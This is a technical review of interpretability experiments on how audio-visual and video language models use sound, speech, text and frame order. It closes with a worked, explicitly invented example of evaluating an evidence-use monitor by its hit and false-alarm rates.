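- Adding a direction: subtract the average activations for neutral recordings from those for angry ones, then add the difference to a late layer while the model processes another recording.
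- Activation patching: replace the activations for one recording with those from a matching recording in the opposite tone.

Adding the "angry" direction to Qwen2.5-Omni raised the share of angry CREMA-D recordings it identified from 36.6% to 100%. A model that answered "angry" every time would also identify 100% of them, and when the direction was added strongly enough, the models did start to mislabel recordings of the opposite class. The intervention therefore shows that the signal can change the answer, but not that the model became better at telling the tones apart. Activation patching also shifted the answer in the predicted direction in all 16 tests on VESUS.

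The location of these edits limits what they show. For DeSTA2.5 on VESUS, the edits were in the last of the model's 32 layers. Changing the activations there is almost the same as changing the answer directly, so we should expect the answer to change.

The logit lens results suggest that some of the underuse may occur because the cue affects the model's scores, but a general preference for one answer outweighs it. The study scores the lens by the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. A model can rank recordings well by this measure and still answer "statement" every time, because even its highest "question" score may be lower than its score for "statement".

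Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro did well when it compared two clips and poorly when it judged one. The cause may be different, but nobody outside Google can examine Gemini's activations to check. If the problem is a preference for one answer, shifting the cut-off between the two answers could correct many errors.

### Blocking the picture

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* applies similar methods to clips with swapped soundtracks, mainly using the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. The model's descriptions scored 23% for matching the soundtrack on swapped clips and 60% on ordinary clips.

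The researchers used the logit lens to turn the activations at each audio token into the nearest word. In the last five layers, many of these words named the sound or its source, such as "drill", "horse" or "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Another language model compared the words with human captions of the soundtrack and scored them 61.4%. The researchers conclude that the model recognises many sounds it leaves out of its descriptions.

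The gap between 61.4% and 23% overstates the loss, because invented sounds lower only the second score. The first reflects how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words. A clip produces many audio tokens, so some words might match by chance. Comparing the decoded words with the caption of an unrelated soundtrack would show how often that happens.

The study's intervention, attention knockout, is better evidence. Attention lets one token draw information from others. The researchers asked the model to describe the audio and blocked attention from its answer to either the video tokens or the audio tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

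| | Ordinary clips | Swapped soundtracks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound blocked | about 10% worse | up to about 50% worse |
| Picture blocked | about 10% worse | about 50% better |

These are relative changes in the score for describing sound, and the two 50% figures come from blocking the final layers. With the picture blocked, scores for describing swapped soundtracks came close to those for ordinary clips, so the information about the sound must already have been available, and the picture was interfering with its use. Some of the improvement may come from fewer invented sounds, since the model is less likely to describe a helicopter's noise when it cannot use the picture of the helicopter.

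On ordinary clips, blocking the sound hardly affected the model's descriptions of it, because the picture suggested much the same sounds. So a correct description of a barking dog, for example, doesn't show that the model relied much on the bark.

The study also compares the answers with the predictions of Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives the picture but not the sound. Qwen2.5-VL's top choice matched 66% of the words that described sounds, and its top three choices included 85% of them. The words "child speaking", which came from the soundtrack of the helicopter clip, were not among its top three. This comparison probably overstates the role of the picture, because Qwen2.5-VL also received everything Qwen2.5-Omni had already written. Once an answer mentions a child, "speaking" is easy to predict from the text alone.

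### Strengthening the speech

Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox often follow a written transcript when it contradicts the speech. To find the cause of this text dominance, Cho and colleagues identified the components that mattered most for answering from text and those that mattered most for answering from speech. They then disabled the text components at the positions of the transcript by replacing their activations with averages. When the conflict concerned an adjective, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that fitted the speech rose from 33% to 82%. When it concerned a number, Ultravox's share rose from 18% to 95%.

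The results show that the speech information survives the conflict, but they don't establish Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the text actively suppresses the speech. Disabling the components that process the transcript is a little like deleting the transcript, and models usually answer correctly when they have only the speech. The results would be the same if the text and the speech both contributed to the answer and the text contributed more.

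Their remedy, back-patching, does not change the text components and processes each input twice. In the first pass, the researchers record the activations at the audio tokens in a late layer, where the activations largely encode what the speech means. In the second, they insert those activations at the same tokens in an earlier layer. The layers that follow then receive a more fully processed representation of the speech, which can influence the answer more. The researchers choose the layers by searching on a small part of the data.

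Back-patching raised the share of answers that matched the speech from 30% to 46% for Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% for Ultravox, averaged over eight languages and four kinds of conflict. Cho and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal balance between speech and text, but a model that picked between the two answers at random would also score 50%. An intervention that only disrupted the models would therefore also raise both scores toward 50%.

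The intervention may only have made Qwen2-Audio's answers more random. In Arabic, German, French, Italian and Portuguese, its 20 scores started between 16% and 47%, and all ended between 45% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from random answers. Ultravox provides better evidence of a real effect, because its score on German time expressions rose from 54% to 67%, further from 50%. An intervention that works should also leave accuracy high when speech and text agree, whereas random answers would lower it to 50%.

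### Frames or position numbers

A video model can infer the order of events from the sequence of the frames or from their position numbers. An ordinary edit changes both, because the software numbers the frames after the editor rearranges them. Researchers therefore have to alter the position numbers inside the model to separate the two.

Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, reversing either the position numbers or the frames. Reversing only the position numbers lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.13 to 1.76%, depending on the question format. Reversing only the frames lowered it by up to 15.45%. They conclude that position numbers contribute little to the model's understanding of time in video.

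Their explanation is causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Information can pass from an earlier frame to a later one but not back, so the order of the frames affects processing even without numbers. In line with this, the model did almost as well when the question's tokens could draw only on the last frame, but lost more than eight percentage points on multiple-choice questions when they could draw only on the first.

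Rahman's July 2026 study used the same intervention on newer models. In one clip, the background changes from pink to blue. The table shows the expected answer for a model that takes the order from the frames and for one that takes it from the position numbers.

| Sequence of frames | Order given by the numbers | Answer from the frames | Answer from the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink, then blue | Pink, then blue | pink to blue | pink to blue |
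| Blue, then pink | Blue, then pink | blue to pink | blue to pink |
| Blue, then pink | Pink, then blue | blue to pink | pink to blue |

With the conflicting input in the last row, Qwen3-VL answered "blue to pink" and Molmo2 answered "pink to blue". Across the questions that offered a reversed answer, Qwen3-VL chose it 2.4 times as often as chance. Molmo2 followed the numbers even though the written timestamps beside the frames matched the reversed sequence.

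The two studies' measurements do not conflict. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which use causal attention, as Qwen3-VL does. In Molmo2, visual tokens can attend to later frames as well as earlier ones, so the sequence affects processing much less and the numbers matter more. The Molmo2 results contradict only the broader claim that video models in general get their information about time from causal attention. The type of attention isn't the whole explanation, because PerceptionLM also uses causal attention but falls between the other two families.

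Rahman's scoring is also more informative. Shi and colleagues measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, but it would fall whether the model followed the reversed frames or was confused by them. Rahman scored each answer against both the original and the reversed order, which tells these two cases apart.

Molmo2 uses the frames to identify the colours and the frame numbers to put them in order. This still counts as using temporal evidence, since the numbers are right in an ordinary clip. Both Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 could pass a test with reversed clips. But if a tester rearranges frames inside the model after the software has numbered them, Molmo2 would appear insensitive to an edit that changes Qwen3-VL's answers. Rearranging the video file itself avoids this problem.

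### Testing an evidence-use monitor

An evidence-use monitor is a tool that is meant to identify which part of the input a model's answer depended on. It might use attention, probes or the model's own explanation. Researchers can check its reports against clip pairs, which show whether the answer changed when the cue did.

Suppose a video shows a dog while a bark plays on the soundtrack, and the question is whether the sound is a bark or a doorbell. The test has four steps:

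1. Give the model the original clip, and record its answer and the monitor's report ("sound" or "picture").
2. Replace the bark with a doorbell, and record whether the answer changes to "doorbell".
3. Replace the bark with another bark as a control, and set the pair aside if the answer changes.
4. Compare the monitor's report with what the model did.

A report of "sound" is a hit when the answer followed the edit and a false alarm when the answer stayed the same. The invented counts below compare two imaginary monitors on 100 pairs in which the model answered the original correctly.

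| | Answer followed the edit (60 pairs) | Answer stayed "bark" (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A reports "sound" | 54 | 30 |
| Monitor A reports "picture" | 6 | 10 |
| Monitor B reports "sound" | 42 | 4 |
| Monitor B reports "picture" | 18 | 36 |

Monitor A has a hit rate of 54/60, or 90%, and a false-alarm rate of 30/40, or 75%. Monitor B's rates are 70% and 10%. A has more hits, but its reports of "sound" add little information. When A reported "sound", the answer followed the edit in 54 of 84 cases (64%), hardly more than the 60% for all pairs. For B, the figure is 42 of 46 (91%). The false-alarm rate is essential because a tool that always reported "sound" would have a hit rate of 100%.

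All 100 original answers in this example were correct, including the 40 that did not follow the edit. The picture of the dog was enough to produce the right answer, so a monitor that inferred use of the sound from a correct answer would raise a false alarm on each of those 40.

A monitor that relied on a probe could fail in the same way, reporting "sound" whenever the bark was readable in the activations, whether or not the bark affected the answer. With DeSTA2.5, for example, a probe could separate questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" every time. A monitor of this kind would report for every recording that the model had used intonation.

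Attention can also overstate how much a model relies on sound. In the study of swapped soundtracks, Qwen2.5-Omni placed 40 to 50% of its attention on the audio tokens in the first few layers when generating its answers, and almost none in later layers. A monitor that used the early layers would report heavy reliance on sound even for descriptions that came largely from the picture.

The clip pairs are also an imperfect standard, because a model will sometimes guess correctly on both clips and appear to have followed the edit. Repeating each question with the options in reverse order would expose many of these guesses.

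Cases where two cues support the same answer are harder to interpret. In the original clip, the sound of the bark and the sight of the dog may both contribute to the answer "bark". If the picture alone is enough to keep the answer at "bark" after the edit, the sound was not decisive, but it may still have made the model more confident. If it did, a monitor that reports "sound" for the original clip is right if it means that the sound influenced the answer, and wrong if it means that the sound decided it. The monitor's developers should specify which of the two it claims to report. Testers can check a claim about influence by comparing the model's probabilities for "bark" before and after the edit.
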